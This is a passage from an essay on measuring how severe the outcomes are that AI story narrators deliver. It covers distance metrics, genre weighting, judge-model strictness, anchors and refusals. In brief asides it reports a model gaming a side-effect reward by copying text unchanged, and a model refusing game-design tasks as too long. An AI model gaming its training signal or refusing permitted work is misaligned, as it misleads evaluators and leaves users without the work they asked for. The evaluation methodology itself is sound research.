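Some targets are distributions, for example when a game's rules set the odds. Suppose a player has agreed to a curse that ends half the time in a brief setback (severity 2) and half the time in death (severity 6). A model narrates the curse many times, always with an outcome of severity 4. The mean signed error is 0 because the target also averages 4, but the player never gets either of the promised outcomes.

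The earth mover's distance, also called the 1-Wasserstein distance, detects this. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each movement counts as the share of outcomes moved times the number of levels they move. Here, half of the model's outcomes have to move down 2 levels and half up 2, so the distance is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

For an ordered scale there is a shortcut, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses for survey answers from 1 to 10. Let *F*(*k*) be the share of target outcomes at level *k* or below, and *G*(*k*) the same share for the model. Then

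distance = Σ |*F*(*k*) − *G*(*k*)|,

where *k* runs over the levels from 0 to 5. For the curse, the two shares differ by 0.5 at levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, which again makes 2.

A simpler measure, the total variation distance, adds up the differences in share at each level and halves the sum. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) points out that it treats all disagreements alike, however far apart the answers are. The grim city had a target distribution of 50% 4s, 40% 5s and 10% 6s. A narrator that always delivers a 4 has a total variation distance of 0.5 and an earth mover's distance of 0.6. One that delivers a 4 half the time and otherwise lets the thief off completely has the same total variation distance, but its earth mover's distance is 2.6.

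The curse example is artificial, but models do answer this way in surveys. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes one case where middle-aged American men's answers spread widely over a ten-point scale, with 37% choosing 10, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5. Narrators may or may not hedge in the same way, since describing an outcome is different from answering a survey.

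*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) divides the distance by the largest possible value, which is the number of answers minus one, and subtracts the result from 1 to get an agreement score. On the severity scale, the narrator of the curse would score 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. That score looks high for a model that got every telling wrong, so the plain distance in levels is easier to interpret. The same paper leaves refusals out of the distance and compares them separately. A severity test should do the same, because a narrator that declines to continue the story hasn't given an outcome with a severity of 0.

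The earth mover's distance also lacks a direction, but testers can recover one by separating the levels where *G*(*k*) is larger than *F*(*k*) from those where it is smaller. The model has too many mild outcomes where *G*(*k*) is larger, and too few where it is smaller. For the curse, each group of levels contributes 1 to the distance, so the narrator is as merciful as it is harsh. The difference between the two contributions always equals the difference between the averages.

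Testers should calculate the distance for each scene before averaging. If they pooled the outcomes of all five stories, the narrator that delivered 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would appear to match the targets perfectly. Like the other averages, this distance treats the levels as evenly spaced, which *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as a reason for caution.

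### Why each genre should count equally

A test rarely has the same number of scenes in every genre, and the imbalance can determine which model scores better. Suppose a test has 80 cozy scenes and 5 each of comedy, adventure, horror and grim fantasy, with the same targets as before. A narrator that always delivers a 1 hits the target in all 80 cozy scenes and misses by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in the other genres, so its mean absolute error is 0.5. Model B, which follows every genre but is a point too mild, has an error of 1.0 and looks twice as bad.

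The solution is to average within each genre, then average the genres. Statisticians call this macro-averaging. The narrator that always delivers a 1 now scores (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/5 = 2.0, and Model B still scores 1.0. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (2019), a competition in rating the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale, used macro-averaging because some ratings were far more common than others. The study of monsters did the same because its game has many more weak monsters than powerful ones.

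A constant answer can score well on a lopsided set of cases, as a forecasting simulation shows. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price that was usually low but occasionally leapt. A statistician who knew how the price was generated forecast its true expected value each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) because the median minimizes absolute error, and the median was well below the mean. The statistician did much better on squared error (5.07 against 7.61), which the mean minimizes.

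Gneiting concludes that evaluators should announce the score in advance or say which feature of the distribution they want. The proposed severity targets meet this requirement when scored by absolute error, since each is the median of the readers' picks.

Weighting genres equally has drawbacks too. The average for a genre with five scenes is unreliable, but macro-averaging gives it as much influence as the average for a genre with eighty. The result also depends on how testers divide stories into genres. If they split horror into ghost stories, slashers and cosmic horror, horror counts three times instead of once. Testers should settle the list of genres when they set the targets. It also helps to publish each genre's signed error. Model A's errors, which range from +2 in the cozy story to −2 in the grim one, are more informative than any of its averages.

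Equal weights for each genre are better for finding out whether a model can adapt. A company might have good reason to weight genres by how often people play them instead, since that measures how satisfied its average player will be. If 80% of its players want cozy stories, a narrator that does well in those will satisfy most of them.

### Steering and side effects

A narrator may also respond to a request by changing the wrong thing. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this for rewriting. They asked models to change texts in specific ways, such as "make it longer" or "slightly more formal", and used fixed formulas to measure four qualities: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They rescaled each quality to run from 0 to 1 and treated each text as a point in a four-dimensional space.

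Call the original text **z**₀, the text the user wants **z**\* and the model's output **ẑ**. The steering error is the straight-line distance between what the user wanted and what the model wrote:

steering error = ‖**z**\* − **ẑ**‖.

Now draw a line from the original text to the goal. Part of the error lies along this line, because the model went too far or not far enough. The rest is at right angles to it and comes from changes nobody requested. If **u** is the direction from **z**₀ to **z**\*, with length 1, and **e** = **z**\* − **ẑ**, then

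miscalibration = |**e**·**u**| / ‖**z**\* − **z**₀‖

orthogonality = ‖**e** − (**e**·**u**)**u**‖ / ‖**ẑ** − **z**₀‖.

Miscalibration is the error along the line relative to the size of the change the user wanted. Orthogonality, Chang and colleagues' measure of side effects, is the sideways movement relative to the total distance the text moved. It is 0 if the model changed only what the user asked for and 1 if every change was a side effect.

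The main test paired 64 texts with 32 goals each, for a total of 2,048 requests. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for a baseline that picked levels at random. Median miscalibration fell with model size, from 0.667 for the smaller version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the larger, but side effects barely improved. Even Llama 3.3 70B, which had the fewest side effects, had a median orthogonality of 0.718.

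Some qualities tended to change together. When users asked for harder reading without mentioning formality, the text also became more formal. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.404 when asked to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when asked to change them in opposite directions.

The same thing could happen with severity and gore. Suppose a player writes "raise the stakes". The tester first runs the scene without that request and gets a severity of 2 and, on a separate scale from 0 to 6, a gore rating of 1. The new target is a severity of 4 with the gore unchanged. The model leaves the severity at 2 and raises the gore to 4. The thief loses no more than before, but the scene describes her cut hand in much more graphic detail.

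The steering error is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. The model made none of the requested change in severity, so its miscalibration is 2/2 = 1. It changed only the gore, so its orthogonality is 3/3 = 1. A test of severity alone would show the same 2-point shortfall, but it couldn't distinguish this model from one that ignored the request. Testers could check whether a model has learned to pair harm with gore by requesting severe harm without gore, such as a bloodless banishment, or gore without lasting harm, such as a gruesome wound that heals by morning.

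When a request doesn't mention a quality, Chang and colleagues use that quality's original value as the goal. This is harder to defend in fiction, because a broken leg usually takes a little more gore to describe than a dropped lockpick, and a player who wants higher stakes in a horror story may expect some blood. Testers would need to record a target and a band for gore too.

The miscalibration measure must be changed before it can be used in a two-sided test, because it drops the sign of the miss. If the model had killed the thief without adding gore, it would have delivered a 6 against a target of 4. That is a 2-point miss on a requested 2-point change, so its miscalibration would again be 1. A narrator that ignored the player would get the same score as one that went twice as far as the player asked.

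Recording whether the model went too far wouldn't distinguish leniency from harshness either. If a player asks for the severity to come down from 5 to 2 and the model delivers a 0, it has gone too far by being too lenient. The plain signed error shows whether the model was too lenient or too harsh. It also avoids dividing by the size of the request. Dividing would make a one-point miss count four times as much after a request for a one-point change as after a request for a four-point change, and it is impossible when the player wants no change.

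Rewarding a model for only one component can make the other worse, as Chang and colleagues found when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler version of the task with two qualities. Training on the full steering error reduced it from 0.300 to 0.119 on average, while orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Training only against side effects reduced orthogonality to 0.025 but raised miscalibration from 0.986 to 1.463. Even before training, the model had copied the text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which avoids side effects completely. A narrator trained only against mercy might learn a similar shortcut and kill the character whatever the player does.

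### Whether both misses should cost the same

Adding the mercy and harshness scores to get the absolute error treats a point of one as exactly as bad as a point of the other. Other fields often reject that assumption. A call center that expects too few calls leaves people waiting, and one that expects too many pays staff to sit idle. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) therefore evaluates forecasts of calls with a penalty that can be steeper on one side, and that becomes the ordinary absolute error when both sides cost the same. For narrators, the equivalent is

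total penalty = *a* × mercy score + *b* × harshness score.

In the three-model example, the choice of *a* and *b* determines the winner.

| Penalty | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 1.2 | **1.0** | 1.4 |
| Mercy doubled (*a* = 2, *b* = 1) | 1.8 | 2.0 | **1.4** |
| Harshness doubled (*a* = 1, *b* = 2) | 1.8 | **1.0** | 2.8 |

It doesn't take a doubling to change the result. With *b* at 1, Model C takes the lead as soon as *a* passes 1.4.

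The best argument for penalizing harshness more is that it can upset people. *Framework proposal for Role-Playing Games as mental health intervention* describes a group of players who talked about a character's death in the following session and reported sadness, frustration, and guilt at not having known the right decisions. The player whose character died said it had affected him more than he expected. Harsh outcomes are also harder to repair within a story. If the narrator was too gentle, it can bring the watch back in the next scene, but if the thief is dead, her player has to undo the turn or start again.

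But in the same account, the player who lost his character felt calm afterwards, and the others felt obliged to finish the journey in the dead character's honor. They also had a guide to help them talk it through, which someone alone with a chatbot wouldn't have. The death may also have suited the story perfectly. Distress at a death is a reason to count harshness more only if the death was harsher than the target, because the score doesn't penalize other deaths.

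Research on younger users gives reasons to avoid both too much dark content and too little. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents worried about role-play with violent characters, and one disliked the idea of a child talking to a killer from a horror film. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use the chatbot service Character.AI, found that they sought out dark and emotionally charged conversations, and many complained that filters blocked legitimate play. Neither study measured how severe the consequences in the stories were. Together, they suggest that how much a harsh outcome matters depends on who is playing and what they want from the story.

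One argument for penalizing leniency more than harshness is that players often complain about lenient models, as they did to Latitude before it trained Wayfarer. Players also complain in the other direction. In a feedback post titled *new player some thoughts*, a user of the game Friends & Fables wrote that its AI game master, like most, raised the tension for no reason and to an inappropriate level. That is one person's opinion, and tension isn't severity, but nobody seems to have counted either kind of complaint properly.

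Even a reliable count showing that narrators are too merciful more often than too harsh would be a poor reason to raise the penalty for mercy. The score adds up every miss, so it already reflects how often they happen, and a higher weight would count that frequency twice. The weight should reflect how much one point of excess mercy harms a player's experience compared with one point of excess harshness.

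A better argument for a higher mercy penalty is that the damage from mercy builds up. One lucky escape does little harm, but after the fifth, the player may conclude that nothing bad can happen and stop caring about the next threat. Undoing a turn won't restore the player's belief that something bad can happen. This argument is plausible for an adventure or a horror story but much less so for a cozy one, where the player wanted safety from the start. Safety signals already remove the lower edge of the band when a player asks the narrator to stop, so the general weights don't have to cover the most serious cases of distress.

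The weights could also change how models behave if developers train on the score. Gneiting explains that a steeper penalty on one side moves the best answer under uncertainty from the median to another quantile, a point with a given share of the distribution below it. If the penalty for mercy is three times the penalty for harshness, the best answer is the lowest point with at least three quarters of the readers' picks at or below it. For the grim city, the ten picks were 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6. A narrator scored against each pick would do best with a 5 if the penalties were equal or the penalty for mercy were double. If it were triple, the narrator would do best with a 6, so the thief would die every time, although only three readers in ten wanted her dead.

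The weights affect a model's score only when it misses the target. A narrator that could identify the target and always hit it would score 0 under any weights, and even with the steeper penalty it would not improve its score by aiming elsewhere.

### Publishing both scores

One way to avoid the dispute is to publish the mercy and harshness scores separately and let readers apply their own weights. The maker of a bedtime-story app could count harshness triple, and a horror platform could do the opposite, without repeating the test. Separate scores are also more accurate in the example, where Model A scores 0.6 for mercy and 0.6 for harshness, Model B 1.0 and 0, and Model C 0 and 1.4. No model is at least as good as another on both scores, so ranking them requires someone to decide how much each score should count.

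Al Hasan and Biswas treat refusals this way. They plot each model's two failure rates against each other and mark the models that no other model beats on both. This can still eliminate some candidates without any agreement on weights. For example, it would eliminate a fourth narrator with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, which would be worse than Model A on both.

One objection to publishing two scores is that people will want a single ranking anyway, since a company can install only one default narrator and training by reward needs a single number. If testers publish the scores without weights, somebody will probably add them up, which gives them equal weights without defending that choice. Equal weights may not be neutral. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) shows that many standard scores for probability forecasts penalize overestimates and underestimates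 unequally, although nobody chose them for that reason. Absolute error penalizes equal misses in either direction equally for any one scene, but a test made up mostly of cozy stories leaves much more room for misses above the targets than below them.

The objection is a good reason to publish more than the two scores, but it doesn't justify merging them. Testers who want a ranking can choose the weights before they see any results, as they do with the targets, and give their reasons. They can also report the weighting at which the ranking would change. In the example, Model B wins unless a point of mercy is more than 1.4 times as bad as a point of harshness, so a reader who thinks it is twice as bad would choose Model C.

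## How to tell a model's bias from an error in the test

A signed error of −0.6 in grim stories could mean that the narrator is too merciful, or it could come from the test. The player may have taken fewer risks in those stories, the scale may have left no room for harsher outcomes, or the judge model may rarely give high ratings. Careful scene design rules out the first problem, and checks on the scale and the judge can rule out the other two.

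### The same leap in several genres

No published test appears to isolate the narrator's choice of severity, so the design below is a proposal that borrows from several methods.

The tester starts with one action and fixes the facts that determine its risk. For example, the thief stands on a wet roof, the next roof is four metres away, the street is four storeys down, and the player types "I jump to the next roof." As with the stolen silver cup, the tester then writes cozy, comic and grim versions, changing the player's note and the target severity but keeping the gap, the height and the rain the same. If the cozy version had lower roofs, a milder outcome there might reflect the shorter fall.

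Every model gets the same player turns and earlier narration, and writes only the last reply. Yu and colleagues instead used a simulated player that picked at random from three actions the model had suggested. That works for checking a game's rules, but in a severity test an overly lenient model could suggest only safe actions and never have to narrate harm, such as a fall. Human players cause a similar problem, because a player whose character has just lost a finger may play more carefully.

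Each scene also needs a version in which a dice roll has already decided that the character fails. In the free version, the model decides whether the thief makes the jump. In the fixed-dice version, the prompt states that the roll failed and she falls short, so the model decides only how severe the consequences are. Suppose a successful jump has a severity of 0. One model has her fail 40% of the time at a severity of 5, and another has her fail 80% of the time at a severity of 2.5. Both average 2 in the free version, but in the fixed-dice version the first averages 5 and the second 2.5.

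The most similar published benchmark is Yu and colleagues', where the game's rules decide whether an event succeeds, but it doesn't measure how severe the consequences of a failure are. If a narrator ignores the failed roll and lets the thief land safely, the tester should record a severity of 0 and also note that the model overrode the roll. A third version, with the roll fixed as a success, would show whether a narrator hurts characters even when the roll succeeds.

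A narrator might also be able to identify which outcome suits the story but fail to write it. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) separated preference from writing ability by having six models choose from a library of 200 narrative constraints instead of writing stories. The constraints were similar in length, shared a grammatical form, and appeared in a new random order in each run. A severity test could offer the narrator seven one-sentence outcomes for the leap, one at each level. If it picks the lost hand for the grim story but narrates a sprained wrist, it probably interpreted the request correctly and softened the outcome in the writing. Choosing from a list is an unusual task for a narrator, though, so the choices can't replace the narrated scenes.

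### How many scenes and replies

Testers need several replies to each scene because a model can narrate the same jump differently each time. They also need many scenes because a model may be lenient about falls and harsh about theft.

Extra replies can't make up for too few scenes. Suppose a test has 20 scenes with 50 replies each. The narrator's average error varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 1 point, and its replies to any one scene vary by the same amount. Treating all 1,000 replies as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.09 points around the mean error. The correct interval is about ±0.44, because the test sampled only 20 scenes. A measured bias of −0.3 would therefore look certain with the narrower interval, even though it could easily be due to chance.

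*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, gives a formula from survey research for the size of this mistake:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of replies per scene and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same scene. Here ρ is 0.5, so the design effect is 25.5 and the 1,000 replies are worth about 39 independent ones. The remedy is to average the replies to each scene first and calculate the interval from the scene averages, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

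Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a comparison of two models needs. Adapted to one narrator's bias, it becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²/*K*) / δ².

Here *n* is the number of scenes, ω² is the variance of the average error between scenes, σ² is the variance between replies to one scene, *K* is the number of replies per scene, and δ is the smallest bias worth detecting. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting that bias and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With both variances at 1 and δ at 0.3 points, the formula gives these numbers:

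| Replies per scene | Scenes needed | Total replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 175 |
| 5 | 105 | 525 |
| 10 | 96 | 960 |
| No limit | 88 | – |

A reasonable plan is therefore about 100 scenes per genre with five replies each, or 2,500 replies per model across five genres. Detecting a bias of 0.1 instead of 0.3 would take more than 900 scenes per genre. The variances are guesses, so a tester should estimate them in a small pilot.

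The five genre versions of one leap aren't independent either. A model that tends to treat falls as comedy may soften all five, so the standard error of an average across genres should treat all versions of an action as one cluster. Miller found that allowing for clusters raised the standard error on one reading test from 0.44 to 1.34. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual correction. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard intervals below a few hundred data points and favors a Bayesian method that models the clusters directly.

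When testers reuse each action across genres, they can subtract the error in the cozy version of a leap from the error in the grim version, which removes whatever is specific to that leap. If the two errors have equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, the difference has half the variance it would have if each genre used different actions. The same subtraction works for two models that narrate the same scenes.

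Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies, to reduce the number of replies needed, because this can change the average as well as the spread. A narrator that gives the thief a bruise (1) in 60% of tellings and a broken leg (3) in the rest has an average severity of 1.8. At temperature 0 it might write the bruise every time, and would then seem milder in the test than the narrator people play with.

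### Whether the score measures severity

An existing creative-writing score may not measure severity, though using one would spare testers from building their own scale. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the rubric of EQ-Bench Creative Writing in *Spoiler Alert*. In this widely used benchmark, a judge model scores stories on 22 criteria. Leading models' stories scored 81 to 84 out of 100, while human datasets scored 44 to 78. Even fiction from *The New Yorker* scored below the models' stories.

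None of the 22 criteria directly covers tension, so Sui and colleagues built a measure of it. At each sentence, a language model reads the story so far and writes 100 possible endings. A second model checks how many match what actually happens, and the share that don't match is the tension score. Stories from *The New Yorker* averaged 0.765, compared with 0.630 for stories by the ten leading models. The gap was much wider in the last fifth of the story (0.607 against 0.215).

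The researchers argue that the rubric must be missing something, since a model's first draft is unlikely to surpass professional fiction. That reasoning partly assumes its conclusion. Better evidence comes from their test of having models plan a story in detail before writing it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, planning raised late tension from 0.137 to 0.340 but didn't significantly change the rubric score, so the rubric apparently doesn't respond much to tension. Five expert readers also ranked six stories in roughly the same order as the tension score (a rank correlation of 0.657), though the sample is small and models wrote all the stories.

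The tension score wouldn't work as a severity score either, since a severe loss can happen without tension. Sui and colleagues also acknowledge that an incoherent story can be unpredictable.

A tester can check a severity judge by changing only the loss a character suffers. For example, three versions of a scene might describe a thief's fall in the same words, but she bruises a knee in the first, breaks a leg in the second and loses a hand in the third. The ratings should rise from 1 to 3 to 5. If they all stay at about 3, the judge may be rating how dramatic the prose is instead of how much the thief loses.

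### The ends of the scale

Suppose a story has a target of 6, the highest level, and a narrator's errors of −1, 0 and +1 are equally likely. An error of +1 should produce a 7, but no outcome on the scale is worse than death, so it becomes a 6. The average is

(5 + 6 + 6) / 3 ≈ 5.67.

The narrator appears too lenient by a third of a point, although its errors favored neither direction before the scale cut them off. At a target of 0, the same errors give scores of 0, 0 and 1, so the narrator appears too harsh by a third of a point. A test with both kinds of story would also show flattening, because the average severity rises by only 5.33 points between targets 6 points apart.

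The milder outcomes in this example really happened, and a player who wanted the thief to die may be annoyed that she only lost a hand. But the test can't show that the narrator is biased toward mercy, because a perfect narrator can get the same score if the judge makes random errors. In that case, the thief dies in every telling, as she should, but the judge reports a 5 a third of the time and can never report a 7. Averaging more ratings won't help, because the average still converges on 5.67, though the median of many ratings would be 6.

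The simplest remedy is to measure a narrator's lean with targets that leave room for errors in both directions. Targets from 1 to 5 are enough for errors of one point, and targets from 2 to 4 for errors of two. But a test of grim stories has to include death, which is at the end of the scale. For those scenes, testers can measure how much the narrator's errors vary in the middle of the scale and calculate what the same errors would produce at the end. If a narrator averages 5.2 at a target of 6 and its errors are like those in the example, the scale's limit accounts for 0.33 of the 0.8-point shortfall, and the other 0.47 needs another explanation.

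### Judges that are strict or cautious

Psychologists and educators studied these problems in human raters long before language models existed. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) catalogs effects that researchers had examined over three-quarters of a century. They include leniency and severity, where a rater scores everything too high or too low, and central tendency, where a rater gives too many scores near the middle of the scale.

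In that literature, a "severe" rater is one who gives low scores. But low scores in a severity test make the narrator look merciful, so "strict" is a clearer word for such a judge.

Judge models can differ widely in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it, a spread equivalent to about 1.3 levels on a scale from 0 to 6. Yet the models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant shift in scores doesn't change a correlation. On a set of English essays, the models' spread was 15–33% of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

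Repeating the ratings doesn't solve this. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated scores made a judge more consistent but not accurate. Adding other judge models may not help either if they share a bias, such as judging wordiness mostly by length. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judge models' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

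Central tendency is harder to notice than strictness because its direction depends on the story. Suppose a judge reports

reported severity = 3 + 0.7(*s* − 3),

where *s* is the true severity. A perfect narrator delivers a 5 in a grim story and a 1 in a cozy one. The judge reports 4.4 and 1.6, so the narrator seems 0.6 points too mild in the first and 0.6 too harsh in the second. Over an even mix of such stories the mean signed error is 0, but the slope is 0.7, which looks like flattening. In a test with mostly grim stories, it looks like mercy.

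*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern when models rated clock drawings, a test for cognitive impairment, from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and gave a 5 to only 22 of the 100 that deserved one. It was able to give a 5, since it gave one to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. Overall, 92% of its ratings were within one point of the human score, and that figure alone would have hidden the problem.

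Showing GPT-5 five scored examples at each level raised its accuracy on the best clock drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language from the prompt made the ratings worse. Clock drawings differ greatly from stories, and newer judges may do better, but some evidence suggests similar caution with text. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine models with people who had rated social media comments for hatefulness. The models generally saw hateful features more readily than the median person, but agreed less readily than expected that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide.

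Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report more favorable results in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. Across 240 combinations of task, judge, prompt and scale, the average rating of sentences for sentiment or toxicity was typically only 0.11 points away from the human average on a scale from 1 to 7. But changing the scale alone could shift a judge's bias by as much as 0.93 points. Judges overrated toxicity on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. For this reason, it is safer to ask a judge how much the character lost and subtract the target afterwards than to ask for the signed error directly, on a scale from "much too mild" to "much too harsh".

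### Anchor texts and what they can correct

The human-rated anchor passages that tie pairwise comparisons to the severity scale are also the main way to correct for a strict or cautious judge. A tester might write ten passages for each severity level, in several genres, and have at least two people rate each one independently. The judge then rates them mixed in with the narrator's replies, with nothing to mark which is which. Any anchors used as examples in the judge's prompt must be different passages, or the check would be too easy.

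If the judge's ratings of the anchors fit the line in the example, the tester can reverse it:

estimated severity = 3 + (reported severity − 3) / 0.7.

A reported 4.4 becomes 5, and a 1.6 becomes 1. The correction also multiplies the judge's random errors by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, so it works best on averages.

Sunkavalli tested how much anchor essays reduce judges' errors. Without correction, the typical error on new essays was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average lean reduced it to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a line with 100 anchors reduced it to 154, but a more flexible correction did worse (178) because it fitted quirks of the sample. Correcting with anchors therefore removed a judge's general lean but left most of its disagreements about particular essays.

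A correction can also replace one kind of mistake with another. At a pass mark of 600, one strict judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. A tester who corrects a strict severity judge should check for new errors in the other direction.

Errors in the anchors' human ratings can make an accurate judge seem to compress the scale. Suppose one reader gives ten passages a 6, but two of them deserve a 5. A perfect judge would average 5.8 on those passages, which would look too low. A second reader would probably average about 5.8 as well, so the tester should choose the passages by the first reader's ratings and compare the judge's ratings with the second reader's. Sunkavalli checked this on four sets of English essays. The judges did compress the scale on two sets, but not on the third, and on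 the fourth they exaggerated the differences between essays. Testers therefore can't assume that a judge compresses the scale just because others do.

*Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments* (Jin and Eckes, 2022) compared several statistics for finding cautious human raters. One statistic that worked well was the correlation between the score a rater should have given and the rater's error. A cautious rater scores strong work too low and weak work too high, so the correlation is negative. For the judge in the example, it would be exactly −1. An erratic judge, whose errors have no pattern, would have a correlation near 0 in the middle of the scale.

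Some judges favor particular numbers regardless of their meaning. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed rating scales, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", then converted the answers back to the original scale. In 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the change in ratings exceeded the judge's normal inconsistency by more than a small margin. On one set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its rating 97.7% of the time when nothing changed, but 80.8% when the scale was reversed.

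Kim and colleagues suggest averaging ratings from both directions of the scale. For severity, the tester would run the judge once with death as 6 and once with death as 0, subtract the second rating from 6, and average the two results. A judge that adds half a point to every rating would score a true 5 as 5.5 the first time and 1.5 the second. The 1.5 converts to 4.5, so the average is 5, which is correct. Averaging doesn't correct central tendency, however. The cautious judge reports 4.4 the first time and 1.6 the second, which converts back to 4.4.

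Each new version of a judge model needs its own correction. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the same essays scored 133 points lower. On a severity scale, a shift that large could make every narrator seem almost a full level more merciful. In the study, rating the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes with high probability.

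### Judges that see the genre

A judge given the story's genre may rate severity relative to that genre, even if its instructions define a broken leg as a 3 in every story. Myford and Wolfe call the human version of this error differential leniency or severity, where a rater is stricter with some groups than with others.

Sachdeva and Boudol found something similar in language models. They estimated how much each of nine models changed its standard for hatefulness depending on which of 14 groups a comment was about, and found a significant change in 82 of the 126 combinations. The analysis allowed for how hateful people had found each comment, but the comments still differed in more than the group. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) avoids this problem by having judges score identical documents under different labels, such as the name of a person or a language model, so any consistent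 difference in scores must come from the label.

In a severity test, genre can influence both the narrator and the judge. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) addresses the same problem in groups of models, where the other models' opinions may change both an answer and its rating. It measures the two changes separately. A severity tester can separate genre's effects on the narrator and the judge by rating every outcome twice, once with the genre shown and once with it hidden.

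Suppose a perfect narrator delivers a 1 in the cozy story and a 5 in the grim one. A judge that sees the genre adds 0.6 to the first and takes 0.6 off the second, so it reports 1.6 and 4.4. These are the same numbers that the cautious judge gave, and a narrator that really was too flat could produce them too. The anchors and the two sets of ratings tell the causes apart:

| Cause | Reported severity, cozy and grim | Anchors rated without genre | One outcome rated under both genres |
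|---|---|---|---|
| Flat narrator | 1.6 and 4.4 | Correct | Same rating |
| Cautious judge | 1.6 and 4.4 | Too high at 1, too low at 5 | Same rating |
| Judge that adjusts for genre | 1.6 and 4.4 | Correct | Higher under the cozy label |

Details in the narration, such as scones, can still reveal the genre to the judge after the word "cozy" is deleted from its prompt. A better method is to reduce each reply to a plain list of losses, such as "she breaks her leg and can't walk for six weeks", and have the judge rate the list. If a model writes the lists, someone should compare a sample of them with the full replies, because that model could also soften the losses.

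The list must keep any fact that changes what the loss means. If healers in this world can regrow a hand by morning, hiding that would raise the severity rating for a lost hand from 2 to 5. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) measures how often a judge's verdict flips when it gets extra context that doesn't change the correct answer, and whether the verdicts become more accurate, since a flip can be an improvement. For severity, the human-rated anchors provide the correct answers. If showing the genre moves the judge's ratings away from them, the final ratings should come from the version without the genre.

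A rater's strong overall opinion may affect every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sunkavalli roughly halved the effect by having judges score each quality in a separate request. Testers who want ratings of gore and mood as well as loss should therefore request each one separately.

### Refusals and broken character

Sometimes the narrator refuses to continue, or steps out of the story to ask whether the player is all right, instead of giving an outcome. These replies need their own code rather than a severity of 0.

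Suppose a grim scene has a target of 5, and a model scores 5 in 90 runs and refuses in the other 10. Counting the refusals as 0 lowers the average to 4.5, so the model seems half a point too lenient even though it hit the target every time it narrated. In a cozy scene with a target of 0, the same rule would count every refusal as a perfect answer.

Dropping the refusals without mentioning them is also misleading. A model may refuse just when it would otherwise have to write a severe outcome, which leaves only the milder ones in the average. Testers should report the share of refusals for each genre beside the severity scores. They can also show how much the missing outcomes could change the average. In the example, it would be 4.5 if all ten missing outcomes had scored 0 and 5.1 if all ten had scored 6.

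When Yu and colleagues asked models to create games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused, saying the output would be too long, and 95% of its responses failed the format check. The researchers flagged its result and based their detailed comparison on the other four models. Scoring the refusals as badly designed games would have treated unwillingness as a lack of skill.

Some replies need two codes. If the narrator cuts off the thief's hand and then adds a note with a helpline number, the tester codes the outcome as a 5 and also records that the model broke character. If the player had just typed "stop, I don't want this", stepping out of the story was the right response and shouldn't count against the model. A reply that ends with the thief still in mid-air has no outcome yet, so the tester can either let the model continue for a fixed number of turns or record the outcome as missing.

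### Errors over long play

A test of single replies can miss errors that build up, because each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next. If the narrator forgets the thief's broken leg, later replies will have her running, and the story will then contain evidence that her leg is fine. If the chance of this is 5% per turn, only about 36% of the stories (0.95²⁰) will still include the injury after 20 turns. The judge scored the reply that broke her leg a 3, but in most of the stories the loss turned out to be much smaller.

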